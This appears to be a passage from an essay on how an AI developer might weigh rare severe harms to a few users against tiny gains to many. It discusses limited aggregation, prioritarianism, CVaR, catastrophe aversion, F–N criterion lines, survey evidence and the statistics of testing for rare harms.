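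Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2025) lists several reasons philosophers give for ignoring the weak claims, including that it would be disrespectful to weigh a lost finger against someone's life, and that nobody may put their own finger ahead of another person's life. These reasons all depend on comparing one person with another, so a large total on one side can't replace a serious individual claim.

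### Circles, mixed groups and bundles

Limited aggregation can also rank options in a circle. Suppose we can save only one of three groups: one person from death, 1,000 people from losing an arm, or a million from losing a finger. Losing an arm is close enough in severity to death for numbers to count, and losing a finger is close enough to losing an arm, but losing a finger is not close enough to death. We should then save the arms over the life, the fingers over the arms, and the life over the fingers.

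Tomlin accepts such cycles as long as the rule is about what to choose and not about which outcome is better. He notes that even a utilitarian's choices can appear to form a cycle, for instance when one candidate for a prize would be especially upset to lose to a particular rival. Privitera (2017) disagrees in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* and argues that Voorhoeve's own attempt to solve the problems caused by cyclic choices fails. Cycles matter for training because no reward that gives each answer a single number can reproduce them. A developer could use Voorhoeve's rule to choose between two finished versions, but couldn't turn it into a score to maximize.

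Tomlin raises a different objection, about groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten from severe impairment, and we should save the ten. We then add the same number of people facing mild impairment to each side. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. If we count only claims that are relevant to the strongest claim on the other side, the people added to the dying person's side count, while those added to the ten do not. Adding enough people could therefore reverse the choice, even though we add the same number to both sides.

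We could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side, and then neither addition would count. Tomlin argues that this also has very counterintuitive results in mixed cases. The objection is serious in practice because an AI system will rarely harm all affected users to the same degree. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, defends limited aggregation against Tomlin but concludes that Voorhoeve's version can't give plausible guidance when there are more than two options. On her account, a person's claim gives us a reason to choose one option over a particular alternative, and that reason may not apply when we compare other options.

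Joe Horton raised a related problem about combining choices, which Hart restates with four groups. Suppose two lost limbs match one case of paraplegia, four lost limbs match one death, and lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death.

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ward | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Option 2 |
| Second ward | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Option 2 |
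| Both together | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Option 1 |

When we combine the choices, the death makes the fingers irrelevant, and five lost limbs can't outweigh a death and 100 cases of paraplegia. Hart shows that every form of limited aggregation has reversals like this but thinks they are acceptable, because claims can interact, just as a football team of better individual players can lose to one that plays well together. That is a reasonable reply, but it means a developer could approve two updates separately and then have to reject them as a bundle.

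### When refusing the trade hurts everyone

Derek Parfit objected that small benefits add up if we face the same choice many times. It seems plausible that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people one extra minute each. But suppose we made this choice once for each person in a community of just over a million people, and always picked the year. Everyone would gain one year but miss out on about a million minutes, or nearly two years.

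The running example works the same way. Suppose the developer faces the choice between A and B 10,000 times, and a different 100 users would bear the loss each time. If the developer always chose B, each user would lose 501 units once and gain about 1,000 units from the other 9,999 choices, at 0.1 units each. Always choosing A would leave every user about 499 units worse off than always choosing B.

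A defender of limited aggregation can reply that a series of choices may be wrong even if each choice would be right on its own, just as taking fifty doses of a painkiller in an hour is dangerous even though one dose is safe. But the fiftieth dose is dangerous because of the other 49, whereas one person's extra year is worth the same whatever we do for anyone else, so the defender needs some other reason why the number of choices matters. Parfit's argument, however, depends on the losses being spread evenly. If the same vulnerable users lost out every time, the small gains would never compensate them.

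Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, reaches a similar conflict with a single choice. A ship carries medicine that can help only one of three islands. The single inhabitant of island A will die without it, the 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and the million people on C will each lose a finger. In thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is in one of three positions, each with a probability of one third:

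| Closer island | More remote island | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, to save 1,000 arms |
| B | C | C, to save a million fingers |
| C | A | A, to save a life |

In every position, limited aggregation favours the more remote island, even though the people there would suffer a stressful delay. It seems to follow that the captain should head for the more remote island without waiting for the fog to lift. But each islander has a one-third chance of rescue either way, and heading for the closer island would spare them the delay, so they would all vote for the closer island if they could.

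Earlier puzzles of this kind depended on the assumption that people would accept a small risk of death to avoid a lesser harm. Kowalczyk's puzzle works without it, because even someone who refused all risk would prefer a quick rescue to an equally likely slow one. Supporters of limited aggregation must therefore give up either the principle that we shouldn't choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects, or the principle that we should choose an option we would favour however the uncertainty turned out.

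The choice depends on when we compare people's claims. An ex ante version compares each person's expected loss before the outcome is known, and it picks the closer island. An ex post version compares the losses people would suffer in each possible situation, and it picks the more remote island. The philosopher Bastian Steuwer argues that attempts to build the ex post version on such claims lead to a dilemma, and that this strengthens the case for the ex ante version.

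Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects the standard forms of both. Suppose we can save either one named Californian or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker has a one in 10,000 chance of dying, so under the ex ante version their claims don't count and we should save the Californian. Francis finds this plainly wrong. In his alternative, a person's expected loss determines how much their claim counts and whether it can make other claims irrelevant, but the worst harm they might suffer determines whether their own claim stays relevant. The New Yorkers' claims then count, and there are enough of them to outweigh the Californian's.

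Francis's rule would still permit version B if nobody could tell in advance which users it would harm. Each user would have a one in 10,000 chance of losing 501 units and would otherwise gain 0.1. The expected gain would be about 0.05, so nobody would have a claim against B. If the developer could identify the 100 users in advance, for example from their medical histories, each would have a claim of 501 units and the rule would select A, even though the final levels would be the same.

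## When harms are uncertain or strike many people at once

Francis's rule permits version B when nobody can tell in advance whom it will harm, and several better-known rules do the same. Suppose a random draw will pick exactly 100 of the million users to fall to 500, while everyone else rises to 1,001.1. Before the draw, each user's expected well-being under B equals B's average, about 1,001.05, while version A gives each user 1,001 for certain. B therefore offers higher expected well-being to every user, including the 100 who will be harmed.

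### Judging prospects or results

An ex ante rule works out each person's expected level and then combines those expected levels. An ex post rule combines the final levels in each possible scenario and then averages the resulting scores, weighting each scenario by its probability. For a prioritarian rule, which applies a concave function g to people's levels before adding them up, the scores are

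Ex ante: g(E[w₁]) + g(E[w₂]) + … + g(E[wₙ])

Ex post: E[g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)]

where E[ ] means the expected value.

Ex ante prioritarianism ranks B first however high we set γ, the strength of the priority given to the worse off. Within each option, all million people have the same expected level, so there is no worse-off person to favour, and B's level of 1,001.05 is higher than the alternative's 1,001. Ex ante maximin also ranks B first, because it compares the lowest expected levels, which are the same two numbers.

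The draw changes nothing for the ex post rules, because the final list contains 100 people at 500 and 999,900 at 1,001.1 whichever users are drawn. A therefore still ranks first under maximin and under prioritarian rules with γ at 2 or 3.

The utilitarian rule gives the same answer ex ante and ex post, because the sum of people's expected levels equals the expected value of the sum. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) explains why anyone who also cares about equality has to choose between the two approaches. By Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, they cannot both rank options by expected social value and respect the ex ante Pareto principle, which favours an option that gives everyone a higher expectation. Ex ante rules keep the Pareto principle, and ex post rules keep expected social value.

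Diamond's coin toss supports the ex ante side, because a rule based only on final levels gives no weight to a fair chance. Consent may also support the ex ante side, since all million users would vote for B if they cared only about their own expected well-being.

Fleurbaey objects to ex ante rules with an example about climate change. In one scenario the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Suppose both regions are at 4 without the change, and the change is equally likely to put either region at 9 and the other at 0. Each region's expected level rises to 4.5, so ex ante prioritarianism ranks the change as an improvement. But if g is the square root, either outcome scores 3, while no change scores 4.

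Version B puts the developer in the same position. With γ at 3, ex ante prioritarianism ranks B highest before the draw but A highest after it, whatever the outcome. Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who shares the decision-maker's values and already knows the outcome. The adviser would recommend A, and the developer can work this out without asking. A defender of the ex ante view could follow Epstein and Segal in replying that the chances people had still count after the draw, but this implies that final well-being levels are not all that matters.

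The ex ante approach also depends on how we describe people. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that a person's prospects can vary with the label we use for them, so the principle is not well defined until we choose the labels. For example, user 48,113 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm under B, while "the first user the draw picks" is certain to fall to 500. Both labels may refer to the same person.

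Ex post rules have their own drawback. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* that these rules violate the ex ante Pareto principle. For example, γ = 2 ranks A above B even though B is better in expectation for every user. Defenders of ex post rules, including Matthew Adler, usually answer that expectations leave out the inequality a risk will produce. That answer applies well to version B, where 100 people are certain to end up far below everyone else.

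A small enough chance of disaster has little effect under either form of prioritarianism. Adler and colleagues contrast this with ex post sufficientarianism, which gives absolute priority to people who end up below a line. With the line at 600, a one-in-a-billion chance that one user ends up at 599 would outweigh any gain to people above 600. Adler and colleagues present the weight the rule gives to unlikely shortfalls as a strength, but they also show that the rule can't rank all options by expected social value and that a small change in circumstances can abruptly change its ranking.

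### One draw for everyone

Suppose that each user under version B faces a separate draw. About 100 users, usually between 80 and 120, still fall to 500. Version G uses a single draw for everyone, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million users fall to 500. Otherwise, they all rise to 1,001.1. A fault that affects some conversations at random would resemble B, while a fault in a shared component might resemble G.

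The expected number of victims is 100 in both versions, and each user's odds are the same in both. The table converts each score into the level that would be equally good if everyone had it for certain, which makes the rules easy to compare. A scores 1,001 in every row.

| Rule | B | G |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1,001.05 | 1,001.05 |
| Ex ante prioritarian or maximin | 1,001.05 | 1,001.05 |
| Ex post prioritarian, γ = 3 | 1,000.95 | 1,000.95 |
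| Ex post maximin | 500 | 1,001.05 |
| Fleurbaey's rule, γ = 3 | 1,000.95 | 1,001.05 |

The utilitarian and prioritarian rules give B and G equal scores because they add up one term per person, and each term depends only on that person's own odds. The sum is therefore the same whether or not the bad outcomes occur together. Ex post maximin, which here takes the lowest level in each scenario and averages those levels across scenarios, scores B as a near-certain disaster but ranks G above A.

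The usual defence of ex post prioritarianism fails for G. Every user has a better expectation under G than under A, and everyone always ends at the same level, so G creates no inequality. Ex post prioritarianism with γ = 3 still ranks G below A. Fleurbaey objects that this makes society more cautious than its members, with no inequality to justify the extra caution.

His alternative starts from the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome, which is the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. If g is the square root, two regions at 9 and 0 are equivalent to two regions at 2.25. The rule then averages these equivalents across scenarios. It ranks the climate change below no change, 2.25 against 4, and it follows people's own expectations when they all share one fate. Fleurbaey proves that a continuous rule must take this form if it meets three conditions:

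- If one option leads to a better result than another in every scenario, it ranks higher.
- If everyone always shares the same fate, the option with the higher expectation ranks higher.
- If there is no risk, an option that makes everyone better off ranks higher.

The price is separability, which these rules violate apart from special cases such as the utilitarian average.

Fleurbaey's rule also ranks G above both A and B, so a developer who followed it would choose the version that might harm a million people over the one that harms about 100. Many readers will find that alarming. Fleurbaey replies that avoiding shared disasters is appealing mainly because a disaster for one generation can threaten later ones, and that a complete list of levels would already include those later people. If they were included, B and G would no longer have the same expected total, because G would have victims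 whom the example leaves out.

A trial reveals much less about G than about B. A large enough sample will probably include someone harmed by B. But testing G on any number of users at once is a single draw, so the chance of seeing the harm stays at 1 in 10,000 unless the testers can recreate whatever triggers it.

### Applying CVaR to users or to scenarios

CVaR averages harm over the worst share of cases, where a case can be a user or a scenario. Switching between users and scenarios can reverse the ranking of B and G. The table uses the worst 1% of cases, and A again scores 1,001 in every row.

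| Procedure | B | G |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR across users in each scenario, then average over scenarios | 996.1 | 1,001.05 |
| Average over users in each scenario, then CVaR across scenarios | 1,001.04 | 996.1 |
| CVaR of each user's own prospects, then average over users | 996.1 | 996.1 |
| CVaR across users, then CVaR across scenarios | 994.7 | 996.1 |

Under G, all users are at the same level in any one scenario, so the worst-off 1% are no worse off than the rest, and CVaR across users misses the disaster. CVaR applied to the population total picks it up, because all users fall together, but misses the harm in B, where the total hardly varies. Even in the worst 1% of scenarios under B, only about 128 users fall to 500, which lowers the average by about 0.06.

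Researchers who study banking networks face a similar choice when they design systemic risk measures, which score the losses of many connected institutions together. In *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, Almen and Dentcheva (2025) distinguish two main ways to build these measures. One combines the losses of the system's units in each scenario, by adding them or otherwise, and then measures the risk of the result. The other measures each unit's risk separately and then combines the risks, which suits units that want to keep their data confidential. But if those measurements use only each unit's own odds, as in the third row of the table, the combined score cannot show whether the units will fail together.

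Measuring each user's risk separately also leads to an odd result when the developer knows the victims. If everyone knows which 100 users version B will harm, each person's outcome is certain, so their CVaR is their final level. The average is then 1,001.05, and B ranks above A. If a draw will choose the victims, B's score falls to 996.1 and A ranks first. Diamond takes the opposite view, that a draw makes matters better. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) give the general reason in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*. When a coin toss assigns two losses to two parties, their average CVaR is never lower than if each had taken one loss for certain.

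Using CVaR at both stages rejects B and G, which makes it the safest of the four procedures in this example. It still ranks G above B at a 1% tail. If we narrow the tail for scenarios to 0.01%, G falls to 500 while B stays near 994, so the ranking of B and G depends on the two tail shares the developer chooses.

Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2019), in *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures*, measure systemic risk as the smallest amount of cash that makes a system acceptably safe, and let the division of the cash depend on what happens. Suppose exactly one of two banks will lose 100. Fixed reserves would have to total 200, but a shared fund of 100 could pay whichever bank suffers the loss.

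The same idea distinguishes B from G. If well-being were transferable, a fund that took about 0.05 units from each user could fully compensate the 100 victims of B. Everyone would then be at about 1,001.05, above their level under A. No such fund could help under G, because everyone would need compensation at the same time. If the harms were deaths or others that money cannot repair, the fund could not compensate the victims of B either.

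### Keeney's conflict

A catastrophe-averse rule prefers the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of victims. It therefore ranks B above G, because the standard deviation of the number of victims is about 10 under B and about 10,000 under G.

This attitude can conflict with fairness. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that, when risks of death are independent, a preference for spreading risk equally across people is incompatible with catastrophe aversion. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) gives an example in which a policy changes two people's chances of dying from 75% and 25% to 50% each.

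| Deaths | Unequal risks | Equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 4/16 |
| 1 | 10/16 | 8/16 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 4/16 |

The expected number of deaths is 1 in both columns, but equalizing the risks makes it more likely that both people die. The probability of two deaths is the product of the individual probabilities, and for a fixed sum, the product grows as the probabilities get closer. Picking the victims in advance is the surest way to avoid an unusually large number of deaths. A strictly catastrophe-averse developer would therefore rather harm 100 named users than give a million users equal and independent risks with the same expected number of harms.

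This conflict is small in large populations, where the correlation between people's risks matters much more than how equally those risks are shared. Moving from 100 named victims to a separate draw for each person raises the standard deviation of the number of victims from 0 to 10, while moving from separate draws to one shared draw raises it to 10,000.

Bernard and colleagues extend the analysis to risks that are not independent. For two people, Keeney's conflict persists as long as the correlation between their risks doesn't fall. It can disappear if equalizing the risks also makes the bad outcomes less likely to coincide. Suppose two people have independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so the probability that both die is 1/8. A policy that gives each a risk of 3/8 and ensures that they never die together improves equality and removes the danger of a double death. Technology can also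 make risks more equal while making harms more likely to coincide. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a car navigation system that evens out differences between good and bad drivers but contains a bug that could crash the system in every car on the same day.

### Is a shared disaster worse?

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews arguments on both sides. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected loss is the same, but he argued that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200, so the government should give priority to the larger threat.

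The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though they don't know which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family splits up. But flying together makes it much less likely that some of them will survive to mourn the others. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. In both cases, the reason for travelling together or separately is the effect on the people left behind.

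Survey evidence for catastrophe aversion is weaker than one might expect. Of the 19 survey results on life-and-death choices that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point towards accepting catastrophic risk, 3 point towards avoiding it, and 3 are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

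A direct test of Keeney's comparison at first gave the opposite result. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), 100 of 118 respondents approved of sacrificing one unidentified person in a group of 100 rather than exposing each member to an independent 1% risk of death. In a later replication, 42 of 53 people preferred to expose everyone to the risk. These choices were hypothetical, and the wording can change the answers, so they are weak evidence about which rule to use for real disasters.

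### Limits on large accidents

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it would treat fatal versions of B and G alike. Some regulators of dangerous installations add a separate limit on large accidents, called an F–N criterion line. N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit has the form

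F(N) ≤ L / Nᵃ

where L sets how strict it is and a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with slope −a.

British practice uses a slope of −1. The Health and Safety Executive treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years, and a line with that slope through this point allows 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years. The Dutch guideline for hazardous installations uses a slope of −2. It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and those with 100 or more once in 10 million years.

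Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that every point on a line of slope −1 represents the same expected loss, since F × N is constant. A steeper line expresses catastrophe aversion. Suppose the harm in B and G were death, with B consisting of 100 incidents that each kill one person and G of a 1 in 10,000 chance of one incident that kills a million. Multiplying frequency by N gives 100 for both, but multiplying it by N², as the Dutch slope implies, gives 100 for B and 100 million for G.

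Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The test depends only on the point where a system comes closest to the line or goes furthest over it. If the line has a slope of −1, a plant that touches it at every accident size from 1 to 1,000 deaths is just tolerable, but it has about 7.5 times as many expected deaths a year as a just tolerable plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people.

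Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use two systems to restate the proof that FN-criterion lines are inconsistent. Each system is allowed at most 1/N accidents per year with N or more deaths. One has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 once every 100 years. Each is at its limit, so the two together should be at the combined limit of 2/N. But together they have 0.11 accidents per year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 with 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02. This is at most 55% of what the rule permits, so an operator who assessed both as one system could let accidents become 1.8 times as frequent and still pass.

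Evans and Verlander would replace the line with expected disutility, which assigns a harm score to each size of accident and averages the scores over all possible accidents. If the score is Nᵃ, where N is the number of deaths, an exponent above 1 still expresses catastrophe aversion, but the regulator still has to choose the exponent. In a survey about road accidents that Rheinberger and Treich describe, people's choices implied an exponent of about 0.84, at which one accident with 100 deaths counts the same as about 48 accidents with one death each.

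## What people say when asked to weigh many small harms against a large one

Arguments against averaging usually rely on the claim that most people would refuse to let many tiny gains outweigh a disaster for a few. Surveys partly support this claim. Many respondents do refuse, but they disagree about where to draw the line, and a large minority give answers that fit none of the rules.

### Two popular demands that conflict

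Economists asked 642 students in Britain and Norway about two demands, no-sacrifice and no-veto. No rule can meet both if it also satisfies weak Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and replication invariance. In the examples, poor people earned £10,000 a year and rich people £50,000. The economists asked whether, if G was large enough, it would be a good idea for a poor person to gain £G while every rich person lost £1, however many rich people there were. They also asked whether, if M was large enough, a poor person should lose £1 so that M rich people could each gain £100.

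Majorities of students rejected both sacrificing the worst-off person and giving that person absolute priority. But the smallest values of G and M they would accept varied widely. For G, 37% of answers were less than a tenth of the median and 15% were more than ten times the median. For M, the shares were 45% and 36%, so about a fifth of answers were within a factor of ten of the median. Nearly a quarter of those who named a value for M thought one rich person's gain was enough.

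Answers like these can conflict in a population of only about 1.1 million. Suppose a student sets G at £1,000 and M at 10, and the steps of the impossibility proof are applied to just over 101,000 copies of a group with one poor person and ten rich people. The rich gain £100 each, then lose £1 each in 101 successive rounds, which leaves them worse off than at the start. The poor share the gains from those rounds, but each poor person's share is less than the £1 they lost. Everyone ends up worse off, although the student approved every trade.

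The student could avoid this result by rejecting Pigou–Dalton or replication invariance. The questions also have a weakness, because losing £1 may not affect the well-being of someone on £50,000. Some students objected for reasons that have little to do with well-being, such as the belief that people should keep what they earn.

### Whether people accept Pigou–Dalton

People support the Pigou–Dalton principle less than its place in economic theory suggests. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) showed 1,028 French adults pairs of lists, each giving the incomes of five people, and asked which list was less unequal. The second list was usually the same as the first, except that one unit had been transferred from a richer person to a poorer one.

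The abstract's figure of up to 60% of respondents rejecting standard transfers includes neutral answers. Across all transfers, 38% of answers called the new list less unequal, 20% called it more unequal and 42% were neutral. Many respondents may also have misunderstood the task, since only 62% of answers identified the second list as more equal when it gave everyone the same income. Among the 448 people who got all of these test questions right, acceptance was higher, at 52%, and outright rejection was lower, at 14%.

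Even in this group, acceptance depended on who took part in the transfer. It was 67% when the richest person gave to the poorest, but 39% when neither was involved. A transfer between two people in the middle leaves the poorest person further behind the recipient, which may be why some people don't see it as reducing inequality. They could still think the transfer made the outcome better, and the principle used in welfare economics is about which outcome is better.

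Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated the weights that best explained each person's answers. For about 70% of the 448 respondents, weighting people by rank fitted better than weighting them by level. In the family of rank weights they used, the standard Gini rule has an exponent of 2. The median respondent's exponent was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the fitting method. In the running example, A overtakes B at an exponent of almost exactly 2, so the median respondent's weights would put A narrowly first. A quarter of respondents had exponents of about 1.4 or less, which would put B first.

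That margin is unreliable. The respondents compared lists of five people with the same total income, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would treat a harm to one person in 10,000. When the researchers estimated the weights without assuming a formula, at most 36% of respondents had weights that satisfied Pigou–Dalton.

Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli used lists of seven or more incomes, chosen to resemble the distribution in the United States. Their participants favoured lists in which the poorest person had more, but gave little weight to the low incomes just above the lowest. These preferences are closer to maximin than to either leximin or a CVaR that averages over several people.

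### Lives, paraplegia and toenails

Health surveys come closer to the trade in version B because the large harm can be death. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) asked British adults to advise the director of a healthcare system who could fund only one of two programmes. The programmes cost the same and cured their patients completely, but patients in the unfunded programme would go untreated.

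The survey used three conditions: a fungal nail infection that causes mild itching, paraplegia, and a fatal autoimmune disorder. Respondents first rated from 0 to 100 how difficult each would be to live with. The researchers dropped 53 people who did not rank the three in the intended order. They also dropped four other responses, which left 389.

Each person then compared the fatal disorder with the nail infection and with paraplegia. For each pair, they were asked which programme the director should fund if each would cure 100 people, or whether the two should have equal priority. Those who chose to save lives were then asked how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding. They could give a number, say that some number would be enough without naming it, or say that no number would be enough.

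| Nail cures that could match 100 lives | Paraplegia cures that could match 100 lives | Classified as | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some number | Some number | Unlimited aggregation | 12% |
| None | Some number | Limited aggregation | 33% |
| None | None | Leximin | 12% |
| Any other combination of answers | | None of these | 44% |

Most people in the last row had given equal priority to programmes that each cured 100 people, usually when the choice was between death and paraplegia. The rules in the other three rows don't allow this if death is clearly worse. The table makes an exception for people who rated the two conditions within ten points of each other, a cut-off the researchers chose after collecting the data. Without the exception, unlimited aggregation falls to 10% and limited aggregation to 25%. With or without it, about a fifth of those who put severity first aggregated without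 limit, and more than half aggregated within limits.

For 71% of respondents, no number of nail cures could outweigh the lives, but only 13% said the same of paraplegia cures. An American survey of 827 people, led by Laura Damschroder and published in 2007, found a similar pattern with smaller differences in severity. In that survey, 40% would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, but only 7% would always choose the ten over up to a million people with paraplegia.

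People who refuse to trade lives for nail cures would probably also reject version B, where each person on one side loses 501 units and each person on the other gains 0.1. They might reject it more firmly, because the developer would be causing the harm and not just failing to cure it.

The 44% are harder to interpret, because a rating of how difficult a condition is to live with does not show how bad someone thinks it is to die. One respondent rated the fatal disorder as harder to live with than paraplegia but still chose to cure paraplegia, because the suffering would otherwise last longer. That is a reasonable view about severity, but it counts as a failure to put severity first under the classification.

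### Insensitivity to large numbers

If people can't grasp how much a billion small harms add up to, their refusal to let those harms outweigh one large harm is weak evidence for limited aggregation. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll have suggested that saving 88 people may not feel much different from saving 87. If each further person saved feels less important than the last, people will give large numbers too little weight.

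Suppose, as a simple model, that the felt value of curing n people of a condition is its severity multiplied by ln(1 + n), and that death is twice as severe as paraplegia and a thousand times as severe as a nail infection. Curing about 10,200 people of paraplegia would then feel as valuable as saving 100 lives. The equivalent number of nail infection cures would have more than 2,000 digits. Someone with this sense of numbers would naturally answer that no number of nail infection cures is enough, and Luptakova and Voorhoeve would classify them as accepting limited aggregation.

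So the explanation could be right, but there is little evidence for it. Young children seem to compress large numbers. When asked to place 3 on a line from 0 to 10, kindergartners put it in the middle, but fourth-graders put it about three tenths of the way along. Educated adults may not compress numbers like this, and how people place numbers on a line may not determine how they value lives.

Some experiments find similar judgments without any large numbers. In one from *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026), 309 participants could save one person, save another person and also help a third, or flip a coin to choose between those two options. When the help was relief from a mild headache, 65.4% flipped the coin. When the help was for something more serious, 36.6% did, and 58.8% chose the option that helped the third person. Insensitivity to large numbers can't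 explain why so many people ignored a single headache. But they may have thought that giving both people a fair chance of being saved mattered more than curing a headache, which is compatible with adding everything up.

Voorhoeve proposes to justify limited aggregation by holding that a lesser harm counts against a death only if the person facing it could permissibly avoid it instead of saving a stranger's life. For example, we may refuse to lose our legs to save a stranger, but we may not refuse to endure a short migraine. Kneer and Viehoff asked people both when lesser harms count against a death and when someone may refuse to bear a harm to save a stranger, and found no significant correlation between the two thresholds. This counts against Voorhoeve's account as a description of how people think, though the account could still be right as a moral theory.

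A survey could test the two explanations by asking people to make the choices between a life, arms and fingers on which limited aggregation gives circular preferences. People who compare individual claims might make circular choices too, but people who merely underrate large numbers should not, because they still give each option a single value.

Unreliable intuitions about quantities also weaken the case for unlimited aggregation. Norcross based part of his argument for it on judgments about millions of people who each face a tiny risk of death. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) objects that people are likely to treat this risk as zero in one of his stories and overweight it in another, which involves poisonous gas. If so, comparing the two judgments shows more about how people perceive risk than about how they weigh headaches against deaths.

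### How much the wording matters

The share of people who refuse to put the more severe condition first depends heavily on the question. Luptakova and Voorhoeve's review describes two American studies by Damschroder's team that compared several wordings:

| Wording | Gave both groups equal priority |
|---|---|
| Reminder that the other group will go untreated | 12% |
| Respondent makes the decision | 21% |
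| Respondent evaluates from a distance | 32% |
| Which group benefits more? | 43% |

People who felt outraged by the idea of rationing, or who were less comfortable with numbers, were more likely to give equal priority, so some of these answers may be protests against having to choose. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked respondents to act as advisers, and this fairly detached role may have raised the figure in their study.

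The researchers also tested whether people favour whatever the health system already does. Respondents who read that the system currently covered only the fatal disorder were more likely than the control group to say that no number of lesser cures would be enough (p = 0.028). The effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for respondents' characteristics or excluded people who had misread the information. They concluded that there was no robust effect, but most of the adjusted estimates were only a little smaller than the original, so the survey may have been too small to settle the question.

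The order of the options also affected people's choices in a survey about AI. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports that 1,789 American adults chose between values for AI systems, such as safety and helpfulness, two at a time. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed the second time. After exclusions, people made the same choice both times for about 79% of pairs. They took longer over the pairs on which they switched, which suggests that they were nearly indifferent rather than careless. The survey had no question about how many small benefits could justify a rare, severe harm, so the results for health and income are only indirect evidence of what people would say about version B.

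### Whether the public should choose the rule

Public institutions have a practical reason to care about these answers. In 1990, Oregon officials proposed ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The ranking placed capping teeth above treating terminal appendicitis, and public outrage led the state to withdraw the plan.

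Giving moderate extra weight to severe illness would not prevent this kind of result. Health economists count benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Luptakova and Voorhoeve consider an ailment that takes away a thousandth of a QALY per year from the age of 20 to 80. In standard cost-effectiveness analysis, 1,000 cases outweigh the death of a healthy 20-year-old, and weights proposed in Norway raise the number to 3,000. The Dutch health authority instead sets a threshold, so patients whose burden is below 0.1 QALY per year have no claim to public money that could pay for life-saving treatment. The British survey suggests that more people would support a threshold than the Norwegian weights, though still a minority.

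Philosophers usually treat judgments about cases as evidence to weigh against general principles, and they may revise either. Surveys show which judgments are widespread and how easily they change, but not which to give up when popular judgments conflict, as the students' answers about income did.

Combining people's answers also requires an aggregation rule. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, point out that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on combining many people's views, often implicitly. The British survey shows how this can mislead. Most respondents said that no number of nail cures could outweigh 100 lives, and most did not say the same about paraplegia. The majority views on the two questions together suggest that the public supports limited aggregation, but at most a third of respondents gave answers that fit it.

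## Tests that measure the worst part of a model's behaviour

A developer who has chosen a rule for combining harms still needs data about the few people who suffer a rare harm, and random testing collects it slowly. If a harm affects a small share p of users, the developer needs to test about 3/p users for a 95% chance of including someone harmed, because the chance of missing every case is then (1 − p)^(3/p), or about 5%. For version B, that means about 30,000 users. If n tests turn up no harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n, so even after 1,000 tests without harm, almost 3,000 users in a million could still be harmed.

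One case is not enough to estimate how common the harm is. A sample of 30,000 contains three harmed users on average, but anything from one to six is normal, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from a third of the true rate to twice that rate. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate, the developer needs to find about 100 harmed users, which takes a sample of about a million people.

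### Why tail averages are noisy

CVaR at 99% is the average level of the worst-off 1%, so with 1,000 users it averages only ten people. About 90% of samples this size contain nobody harmed by version B and give a CVaR of 1,001.1. Nearly all the others contain exactly one harmed user and give about 951. No sample of this size can give a figure close to the true value of 996.1.

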